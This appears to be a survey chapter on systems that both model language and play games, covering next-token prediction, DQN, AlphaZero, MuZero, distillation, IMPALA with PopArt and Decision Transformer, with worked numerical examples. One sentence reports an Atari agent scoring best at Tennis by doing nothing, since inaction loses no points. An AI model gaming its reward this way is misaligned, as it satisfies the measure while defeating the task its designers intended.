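# Models that both predict text and act in games: from single-purpose to general AI systems

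## What it means for one model to write text and play games

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts these weights. A game-playing agent is a program, now usually also a neural network, that takes in the situation in a game and picks a move or presses a button. Until about 2021, these were largely separate kinds of system, and neither could do the other's task. Researchers then began to train single networks to do both, such as DeepMind's Gato (2022), which was trained on 604 tasks.

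*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls chess engines "silent experts" because they play better than any human but give no reasons. General language models explain moves fluently but play much worse. On a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen connected a chess network to a small language model and trained the combination, QUEEN, until it played at 2697 and explained its moves in English. QUEEN both writes text and plays a game, but the only game it plays is chess. Whether such a system is "general" depends on what one counts, so some terms need defining first.

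### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, builds on the fact that these step-by-step probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text:

P(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

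Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as a first word, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.2 after "the cat". The opening "the cat sat" then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand.

Training needs a large body of existing text. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) states the goal as finding the weights that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of all the true next tokens. To write new text, one runs the model on a prompt, adds either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and runs the model again on the extended text.

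### Choosing actions with a policy

Game playing has a different vocabulary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent's policy turns what the agent has observed into an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. Usually there is also a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. An episode is one complete run, such as a full game of chess. In Murphy's example, a conversation with a chatbot is also an episode, and its length depends partly on the user.

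The agent's aim is a high total of future rewards, called the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for winning is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by winning sooner.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) applied this scheme to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and its software became a standard test. Each observation is one screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and each action is one of 18 joystick inputs. The reward is typically the change in score since the last screen, and the episode ends when the game does. In the paper's experiments, the agent acted 12 times per second of play.

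A single screen often doesn't contain enough information to choose an action. For example, a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Classical theory assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that real agents often observe only part of that state and may need memory. A language model has this kind of memory built in, since each prediction can depend on earlier tokens, up to a maximum length.

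### A chess move and a joystick press

Chess makes the connection between the two vocabularies easy to see, because players already write their moves down. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues used a notation that gives a move's starting square followed by its destination, so a bishop going from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". Their vocabulary had 77 tokens, 64 of them squares. They trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on up to 200,000 games in this form. The basic version received no picture of the board or statement of the rules.

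Now give the model this text:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1

The next token has to be a square. The bishop on f1 can legally move to five squares (e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6), and in the recorded game the player chose b5. Moving to g2 would be illegal because another piece stands there. Predicting the square is ordinary next-token prediction for a language model, and it also amounts to choosing a chess move. With enough games to train on, the model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

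For a model that predicts text to play a game with a joystick, each action first needs a number. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* for the Atari games assign 0 to doing nothing, 1 to the fire button, 2 to up, 3 to right, 4 to left, and so on up to 17. There are 18 actions because the joystick has nine positions, each with the button pressed or not. According to *CALE* (2024), all the games share this set. A stretch of play then becomes a sequence like "screen, 3, screen, 3, screen, 1", with each screen cut into tokens. A network chooses an action by predicting the number that follows the latest screen. Ordinary language models can also choose actions from a written list, and the prompts in *Atari-GPT* (2024) give them the numbered options.

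Text generation can also be treated as a series of decisions. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) does this by taking the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. When a model writes alone, the next state is the old text plus one token, but in a game it also depends on how the environment responds. That response, such as an opponent's move or a new screen, may be unlike anything in the training data.

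### What each kind of training needs

Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of what a player saw and did. Murphy describes it as a classification problem, with the observation as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. It uses no reward. The calculation is essentially the same as in language-model training, with button presses in place of words. A recent example, *NitroGen* (2026), was trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, with the players' actions extracted automatically.

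Copying has two weaknesses. First, the copy depends on the quality of the original. Toshniwal and colleagues remark that the strategic ability of a chess language model is closely tied to the games in its training set. Second, a policy's earlier actions determine what it sees later, so, as Murphy points out, it can make few errors on the expert's recordings and many when it acts on its own. For example, a cloned driver might drift a little towards the kerb. The careful human driver never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back, and the next error is likely to be larger.

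Reinforcement learning needs a score, and normally an environment in which the agent can fail many times without serious consequences. The agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to higher returns more likely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained with a simple score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero started from random play and needed no human games. But the result of a game doesn't show which moves caused it, so the method needs a very large number of games, and the team used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate them.

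The agent also learns to raise whatever the reward measures. Bellemare and colleagues got their best result in Tennis and two other Atari games from a policy that did nothing, because a player who doesn't play loses no points.

Fine-tuning continues training from the weights of an already trained model, on a smaller and more specific set of data, using either copying or a reward. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent called VPT that first learned the building game Minecraft by copying contractors' keyboard and mouse actions, and was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning until it could find diamonds. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned QUEEN first on example explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for a pool of 15,000 positions, and then repeatedly on improved versions of QUEEN's own explanations. Over seven rounds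 its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

### One design or one set of weights

Researchers called game-playing systems "general" long before those systems could write text. Bellemare and colleagues sought algorithms with "general competency" that would not need tailoring to each domain. In the AlphaZero paper, which has "general" in its title, Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They "trained a separate instance" for each game, so the network that beat the leading chess program had not been trained on Go.

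DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, is a later example of the same thing. They call it a general algorithm, and it handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. But it learned separate models and policies for those tasks, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. Its developers acknowledge this and name a single world model across domains as a direction for future research.

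This doesn't make the older claims false, because they are about a learning method, and a method that works on a new problem without weeks of expert adjustment is useful. But they don't establish how much any one trained network can do. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Gato, stresses the difference between using one network design for all tasks and using one network with the same weights for all tasks. It also notes that some earlier agents did share weights across many tasks, though only within a single family such as Atari.

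If chess and shogi have separate networks, training on shogi cannot affect the chess player. If they share weights, training on shogi also changes the weights that produce chess moves, which may make chess play better (transfer) or worse (interference). A shared network also has to identify the task from its input, which a chess-only network never has to do. The first thing to check in any claim of generality is therefore how many sets of weights the system contains.

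### Range, level and speed

Even a single set of weights can be "general" in several senses. Luo and colleagues, for example, treat playing one game well and transferring to another as "separate achievements". It helps to answer three questions separately.

- **Range:** how many kinds of task does one set of weights cover?
- **Level:** how well does it do each of them?
- **Speed:** how much practice, or how many recordings, does it need to learn a new one?

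An agent's level of play is always judged against a baseline, and the baseline can be poor. In the Atari game Seaquest, the best learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tested scored 665, while a human scored 156. But the human was a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, and a program that repeated the same action throughout scored 160.

Measuring how fast a model learns requires fixing how much experience it gets. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on Atari with 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours of play at the console's normal rate, and separately with 400,000 frames, or about two hours. A model can score high with the first budget even if it learns very slowly. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) ties intelligence itself to the efficiency of learning, arguing that unlimited experience can produce high skill at any number of tasks.

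An invented example shows how the three can vary independently. Network A plays ten games at half an expert's score and needs 100 hours of practice to reach that level in an eleventh game. Its developers then build three successors.

| Network | Games covered | Score, as a share of an expert's | Practice needed for a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 100 hours |
| B | 20 | 50% | 100 hours |
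| C | 10 | 90% | 100 hours |
| D | 10 | 50% | 5 hours |

B learned from recordings of ten more games than A, C trained for longer on the original ten, and D has a new design that adapts from less practice. Each improves on A in only one column. A press release could call either B or D "more general" than A, but for B this would mean learning from more games, and for D it would mean needing less practice to adapt.

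Real systems can gain on one measure and lose on another. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that a model trained on only 12 tasks did better on them than a model trained on those 12 and 88 others. The researchers also assembled a bank of policies, each trained on a subset of the 100 tasks, and assigned each task to a policy in advance. Across all 100 tasks, the bank succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the model trained on all of them. Narrow training is not the only possible cause of the difference, because the researchers also selected among saved versions of the policies and changed how they ran. Someone who saw only the results might mistake the bank for a single network that had become better at everything, but no one set of weights in it had to cover all 100 tasks.

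## 2013–2021: one learning method, a separate network for each game

From 2013 to 2021, researchers who wanted one learning method to work for many games usually trained a separate network for each game. DQN (deep Q-network), a program from the London company DeepMind, set the pattern. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested it on seven Atari games, giving it only the screen, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of available actions.

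### DQN: a value for every button

DQN learns a quantity called Q(s, a). This is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values could simply take the action with the highest one. Nobody can supply the correct values in advance, so DQN builds its training targets from the reward it receives and its own prediction for the next screen:

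target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, (target − Q(s, a))².

Suppose the network predicts that moving left in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, is worth 2.5. The agent moves left and scores 1, and the best action on the next screen has a predicted value of 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The prediction was 0.48 too low, so training raises it. That raises the targets for the screens that lead to this one, and over millions of steps the predictions for earlier actions come to include the later rewards they made possible.

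The network receives four recent frames at once so that it can detect movement. Each frame is in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network outputs one value per action. Early in training the agent acts entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to 10% over the first million frames. DQN stores its last million frames and trains on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Without random sampling, an agent that had lately been moving left would train almost entirely on the left side of the screen. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version, which covered 49 games, also computed its training targets with a frozen copy of the network, so that they did not shift with every update.

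In the 2013 tests, DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human, and it also beat the human at Pong and the racing game Enduro. In Seaquest, it scored 1,705, while the human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues said DQN fell short in games like Seaquest because they require a strategy over long stretches of time.

The agents for all seven games used the same network design and settings, with one exception. They normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders this made the blinking lasers invisible, so there the agent chose on every third. Each training run began with random weights and used screens from only one game. The number of outputs also differed, from 4 to 18, because the games have different numbers of valid actions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The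 2015 system likewise had one design but 49 sets of weights, one for each game, although the economics survey describes it as "a single convolutional neural network" playing 49 games.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move in training, the program uses the network to explore 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, lead to good predicted results, or have had few visits so far. The share of visits each move receives, π, gives a better guide to the position than the network's first guess. Silver and colleagues trained the network to reduce

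(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual result z, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards those the search produced. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the network.

After nine hours of training, in which it played 44 million games against itself, the chess player played a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 28 games and drawing 72. The shogi player trained for 12 hours and beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

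The chess and shogi networks could not play each other's games because their inputs and outputs had different sizes. The chess network read an 8 by 8 grid with 119 layers of information and chose among 4,672 encoded moves, while the shogi network read a 9 by 9 grid with 362 layers and chose among 11,259. The program also needed the rules of each game to work out the position after every simulated move in its search.

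MuZero removed the need for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the game simulator with a network in three parts:

- A **representation** function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
- A **dynamics** function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
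- A **prediction** function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and an expected return, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search uses only these hidden states. In training, the program follows a recorded game for five steps and compares its predicted rewards with the recorded ones, its predicted returns with the later returns, and its predicted move probabilities with the search results. It doesn't have to predict the next screen, so it can ignore details that don't affect play.

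MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. One algorithm could now learn both board games and video games, though it still trained a separate network for each game.

The most expensive specialists of the period played modern competitive games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, with a separate agent for each of the game's three races. OpenAI Five, the subject of *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trained for ten months and defeated OG, the world champions at the team game Dota 2. Because the publisher kept updating the game and OpenAI kept changing the network during training, OpenAI developed a technique it called surgery, which transferred the trained weights to the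 altered version so that training didn't have to start over. Either system would have needed more training to handle a substantially different map or set of rules, since neither could read a description of the change and adjust its play.

### Copying several experts into one network

A single network trained with DQN on several games in turn played worse than separate networks trained on one game each. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) got 83.5% of the performance of three separate networks when they trained one network on three games. With ten games, early attempts did no better than chance on most of them. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a joint DQN on eight games. It often played a few of them reasonably well, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little progress in others, such as Breakout and Pong.

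Both teams worked around the problem in the same way. They first trained one expert DQN per game, then trained a single "student" network to copy all the experts. This is behaviour cloning with networks in place of human players. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the teams posted their papers on the same day.

The student does not copy the experts' Q-values directly, because these can be in the thousands in one game and below ten in another. A formula called the softmax first turns them into probabilities:

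p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the formula separates good actions from slightly worse ones. Suppose an expert values "left" at 1.02 and "right" at 1.00. With τ = 1, their probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%, so the student learns almost nothing about which to press. With τ = 0.01, the setting Rusu and colleagues chose, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The student has to match numbers between 0 and 1 in every game.

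On the three games where joint DQN had reached 83.5%, the copying student reached 116.9% of its teachers' performance. A larger student covering ten games reached 89.3% overall, with 155% of its teacher's score in Seaquest but only 32% in Space Invaders. Parisotto and colleagues' eight-game student averaged 127% of the expert's score in Breakout, 59% in Crazy Climber and 28% in Seaquest. The 2020 survey therefore overstates the results when it describes the students in both papers as matching or outperforming their teachers. Rusu and colleagues' student was also helped by a label that identified the current game and switched the network to a separate set of final layers. In the three-game version, the games shared about 90% of the weights.

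Parisotto and colleagues also measured the speed of learning. They trained a larger student on up to 13 games, then used its weights as the starting point for DQN on a new game. After two million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 102, while one that started from random weights scored 5. They suggest that the student had already learned from Pong how to track a ball. Pretraining slowed learning in Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any the student had trained on. After ten million frames, the pretrained network scored 23 and the one that started from random weights scored 34. Training on other games could therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how similar the new game was.

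Copying has an obvious cost as a route to generality, which is that someone must train an expert for every game first.

### IMPALA: learning many games at once

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, returned to training one network on everything by trial and error, with far more experience. Many copies of the agent play at the same time and send their recordings to a central learner, which updates the weights and sends them back. The copies always play with slightly outdated weights, so the learner corrects for the difference. The system could process 250,000 frames per second. To train on many tasks, the team assigned different copies to different tasks, without telling the network which task it was playing.

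They tried it on two collections. The first, DMLab-30, has 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, including navigation, memory tests and laser tag. One shared network scored 49.4% of human level, while 30 separately trained networks averaged 44.5%. Part of that lead came from automatically tuning the shared network's settings during training. Without the tuning, the shared network scored 46.5%. Espeholt and colleagues saw learning transfer between tasks, particularly in the language and laser-tag tasks.

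On Atari, unlike on DMLab-30, a single network did worse than separate ones. A single network trained on all 57 games, with 200 million frames of each, had a median score of 59.7%, while separate IMPALA networks with the same number of frames per game had a median of 191.8%. The results probably differ because the DMLab-30 tasks share a first-person camera and the same physics, so learning to walk round a corner helps in many of them, while Atari games have little in common in their appearance or rules.

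### How training on one game can damage another

For each batch of experience, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would most improve the result on that batch. When a batch contains several games, their gradients add up, which can cause two separate problems.

One problem is that the gradients from different games conflict. Suppose part of a shared network responds to a small object falling towards the player. In Breakout the object is the ball, and the paddle should move under it. In Space Invaders it is a bomb, and the player should move away. Strengthening the connection from this part of the network to "move towards the object" improves play in Breakout and worsens it in Space Invaders, and weakening it does the reverse. If the two gradients for that connection are +3 and −3, they cancel and the network learns neither response.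 The network can still learn both by recognising which game it is playing and handling the two cases in different parts of the network, but that takes extra training and uses some of its limited capacity.

The other problem is that a game with large scores can dominate the update. IMPALA changes its policy in proportion to

(G − v) × ∇log π(a)

where G is the return the agent obtained, v is the return it expected, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in weight space that makes action a more likely. An error of 500 points therefore changes the weights 125 times as much as an error of 4 points, even if 4 points is a great deal in that game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, found that the average return in Crazy Climber rose above 2,500 during training, while in Bowling it never exceeded 15.

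DQN had dealt with the differences in score scale between games by clipping rewards, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. As a result, the agent learns to collect rewards often, regardless of their size. Clipping also leaves much of the imbalance between games in place, because a game that gives a reward every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute.

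PopArt instead keeps a running average μ and a standard deviation σ of the returns for each game, and measures every error on that game's own scale. The network predicts a rescaled value n, and the expected return is v = σn + μ. The policy update becomes

((G − μ)/σ − n) × ∇log π(a)

This invented example uses averages close to those in the paper. In both games, the network currently predicts an average return, so n = 0.

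| | Crazy Climber | Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Average return μ | 2,500 | 10 |
| Standard deviation σ | 500 | 4 |
| Return G after some action | 3,000 | 14 |
| Error without rescaling, G − v | 500 | 4 |
| Error with PopArt, (G − μ)/σ − n | 1 | 1 |

If the two games push a shared weight in opposite directions, the combined push without rescaling is 500 − 4 = 496, so Bowling has almost no influence. With PopArt, the combined push is 1 − 1 = 0. Rescaling gives Bowling equal influence but doesn't remove the conflict between the games.

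There is a further complication, because μ and σ change as the agent improves. If nothing else changed, every earlier prediction would suddenly be wrong. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights w and the constant b of the last layer each time it updates the averages:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w  and  b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose n = 0.5 in Crazy Climber, so the expected return is 500 × 0.5 + 2,500 = 2,750. If μ then rises to 2,600 and σ to 600, the adjustment changes n to 0.25, which keeps the expected return at 600 × 0.25 + 2,600 = 2,750.

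Adding PopArt to IMPALA raised the median score on the 57 Atari games from 59.7% to 110.7%. The gain was larger without clipping, from 0.3% to 107.0%. PopArt needs a separate value prediction for each game during training, which might have helped simply by enlarging the network. Hessel and colleagues tested this by adding the separate predictions without the rescaling, and this version scored slightly worse than plain IMPALA. The trained policy did not use these predictions when it played, so it had to identify the game from the screen.

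This was the first single network to pass the human median on all 57 games. It was still well behind the specialists, including a version of MuZero designed to learn from less play:

| System | Networks for 57 games | Median score, 200 million frames per game |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, shared | 1 | 59.7% |
| IMPALA with PopArt, shared | 1 | 110.7% |
| IMPALA, separate | 57 | 191.8% |
| MuZero Reanalyze, separate | 57 | 731.1% |

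A median above 100% also allows almost half the games to be below human level.

### XLand, and what stood in the way

All these systems trained on a fixed list of games. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) instead introduced XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which software generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. The researchers trained agents in generations by reinforcement learning, with no human demonstrations. Each new generation began by distilling the best agent of the previous one, much as the Atari students had copied their teachers. The researchers chose the best agent by the whole spread of its scores across an evaluation set, so that high scores in a few games could not make up for complete failure in others.

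The resulting agents showed some ability in almost all of the games held back from training, and the few they failed at completely were ones a human could not do either. This is stronger evidence of generality than the Atari results, because the agents had never practised these games. But every game took place in the same kind of world, with the same body and controls, and the agents did not produce text. Language had only a small place in this line of work. Some DMLab-30 tasks gave IMPALA written instructions, but the network output only movements.

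Researchers named several obstacles to a broader system. Espeholt and colleagues stressed that leading methods could need a billion frames of experience and several days to master a single domain. Hessel and colleagues noted that practising many tasks in parallel is much harder outside a simulator. They also suspected that differences in reward scale between tasks had slowed the field's progress. Training one network on many tasks, they observed, was already more common in supervised learning, where a model learns from correct answers.

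In supervised learning, errors stay on a similar scale from task to task because they usually depend only on the probability the model gave to the correct answer, as in language-model training. The Atari student networks had already learned to play from this kind of error. In 2021, Decision Transformer used it to learn from recorded play, treating actions as items in a sequence to predict.

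## 2017–2022: acting recast as predicting the next token

Decision Transformer took its network design and training method from language models. By 2021, a single language model could handle many text tasks with the same weights.

### One network for many text tasks

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's MultiModel, an early attempt at this kind of range. The model trained on eight datasets at once, covering speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, grammatical parsing, and translation in four directions. Small input networks turned sound, pictures and text into a common format, and a shared network produced the answer one token at a time. The same English sentence might need translating or parsing, so each output began with a command token, such as "To-Parse-Tree", that specified the task.

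Training on all eight datasets helped most where data was scarce. Accuracy on speech rose from 23% to 41%, and the share of fully correct parse trees rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. Adding only the image-classification data to the parsing data raised that share to 12.7%, although photographs have no obvious connection with grammar. Accuracy on image classification fell from 67% to 66%. These figures may overstate transfer, because some layers of the joint network could draw on 240 small sub-networks, compared with 60 in the single-task versions. MultiModel was also well behind specialist systems. It scored 30.5 on a standard measure of translation quality from English to French, while the best system scored 40.5.

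MultiModel could do only the tasks for which it had a command token and labelled examples. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could translate, summarise and answer questions at a basic level without either. It had learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Web pages contain translations, summaries and answered questions, so a suitable prompt makes the answer a likely continuation.

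GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", for example, the model would have to continue with "maison". Its weights did not change between tasks. Larger models generally did better across 42 benchmarks, and their advantage was greatest when the prompt contained several examples. A language model could therefore take on a new text task after a few dozen examples, while the Atari agents of the time needed millions of frames to learn a new game.

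### Chess from written moves

Several groups soon trained language models on game records written as text. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights on written chess games, and *The Go Transformer* (2020) did the same for Go. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) converted chess records into English sentences, such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4", before training on them. The models' moves were plausible but not always legal. An earlier chess project with GPT-2 had used a filter to remove invalid moves.

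Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether a model could choose a legal starting square for a chess move. In some training games, they inserted a letter for the type of piece, such as "N" for a knight, before 15% of the moves. They then gave the model the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, followed by one such letter, and it had to name a square from which a piece of that type could legally move. After training on 200,000 games, its answers were legal 100% of the time on 1,000 test positions. The test did not measure whether the model could also choose a legal destination.

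More training data greatly reduced the basic model's uncertainty about the next move, from the equivalent of choosing among about 24 equally likely moves after 15,000 games to about 8 after 200,000. Researchers still use the task. For example, *Chess-World-Model* (2026) compares network designs by how well they track the board over 10 million games.

How well such a model plays depends on the games it copies, as with other behaviour cloning. Decision Transformer addresses this by adding to the record a number that shows how well the rest of the game went.

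### Decision Transformer: asking for a high score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded episode as a sequence of three repeating items:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

Here s is the state the player observed and a is the action the player took. R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with no discount for later ones:

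R̂_t = r_t + r_t₊₁ + … + r_T

Nobody can know this number while the game is still running, but in a finished recording it is a simple sum.

The network reads the last K steps, which was 30 in most of the Atari experiments, and at each state it predicts the recorded action. When the actions come from a fixed list, training minimises

L = −(1/K) × Σ log p(a_t | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂_t, s_t)

where the sum runs over the K steps in the window. This is the loss used for language models, applied only to the action tokens. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the squared error takes its place. Without the R̂ tokens, the method would be behaviour cloning. With them, the network learns which actions players took in episodes that went on to earn a particular return.

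An invented maze shows how this works. Every move costs one point, so a shorter route has a higher return. A player who wandered at random left ten recordings that start in room A:

| Route | Recordings | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → exit | 1 | −2 |
| A → B → D → B → exit | 3 | −4 |
| A → C → D → B → exit | 6 | −4 |

Behaviour cloning copies the overall frequencies, so from A it goes to C 60% of the time. Decision Transformer learns separate frequencies for each return-to-go. At A with a return-to-go of −4, six of the nine matching recordings went to C. At A with a return-to-go of −2, the only matching recording went to B. If the network initially gives B a probability of 0.4 in that case, the loss is −log 0.4 = 0.92. Training raises this probability, and when it reaches 0.9 the loss is 0.11.

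To make the agent play well, the user starts it in A with a target of −2. The network picks B, the move earns a reward of −1, and the program subtracts that reward from the target, leaving −2 − (−1) = −1. In all ten recordings, the player went straight to the exit when in B with −1 remaining, so the agent copies that move. It therefore takes the shortest route, which the player took in only one of the ten recordings.

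A target of −1 from A would match no recording, so training does not determine what the network would do. But a target higher than any return in the data can still work. Chen and colleagues set targets of about five times the best recorded return in two Atari games and found that in one, Seaquest, the agent could sometimes extrapolate beyond its data.

They compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a relative of DQN that learns from recordings and deliberately keeps its value estimates low. The Atari recordings were 500,000 steps per game from the training of a DQN agent, 1% of the full set. A random player scores 0 on this scale and a professional gamer 100:

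| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

These results are mixed, and the Breakout score varied widely between training runs. Decision Transformer beat CQL much more clearly when the reward came long after the action that earned it. In one task, an agent could open a door in the third room only if it had picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Q-learning methods like CQL have to pass the value of the reward back through every step in between, but in Decision Transformer's data each step of a successful episode is already labeled with the final result.

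Chen and colleagues also tested whether Decision Transformer did more than copy the best recordings. On the key task, behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%. On a set of simulated robot tasks, cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. With plentiful data, the return-to-go may therefore serve mainly to select good examples. With the small Atari datasets, selection alone was not enough. Cloning the best 10% scored only 28.5 in Breakout, which suggests that Decision Transformer also learned something useful from the poorer games.

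All of these systems were still specialized. Chen and colleagues used the GPT architecture, but they trained a separate network for each Atari game and trained none of them on text.

### Trajectory Transformer: predicting the consequences too

Decision Transformer outputs an action without predicting what will happen next. At the same time, Janner, Li and Levine developed the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions (*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, 2021). Each number in the state and the action becomes a token, as does the reward, so one step for a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors takes 17 + 6 + 1 = 24 tokens. The training loss covers all of them.

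The model plans with these predictions using beam search, a method from language generation. It generates several next steps, extends each one, and keeps only the sequences with the highest total of predicted rewards and predicted return-to-go. After looking ahead a set number of steps, the agent takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. In the maze above, it would compare a predicted −2 through B with a predicted −4 through C. Unlike MuZero, Trajectory Transformer predicts the observations themselves.

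Trajectory Transformer's predictions for a simulated humanoid still looked the same as its actual movement after 100 steps, while an earlier type of model became inaccurate after a few dozen. On nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, Trajectory Transformer's average score was 78.9, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. But it could take several seconds to choose one action, which is too slow for most real-time control, while Decision Transformer needs only one prediction per action.

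### What the method gives up

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot try something new and see what happens. It also has difficulty combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording runs from the start of a maze to the middle and ends there without a reward, and another runs from the middle to the goal. Q-learning gives the middle a high value because of the second recording, then passes that value back along the first. Decision Transformer labels every step of the first recording with a return of zero, so it has no example of a high return from the start.

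The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach. Janner and colleagues' comparison includes mazes that a simulated four-legged robot must cross, using recordings that contain no complete routes. Decision Transformer scored 0 in all four of the larger mazes, while a Q-learning method scored between 39.6 and 71.2. Trajectory Transformer scored between 60 and 100 when Janner and colleagues used the values from that Q-learning method to guide its planning.

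A sequence model can stitch. In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a version of Decision Transformer on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points. It found nearly optimal paths, and 15.8% of the paths it generated joined pieces of different walks. Further practice can also make up for gaps in the data. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a later version that continues to train on its own play and acts with some randomness so that it explores.

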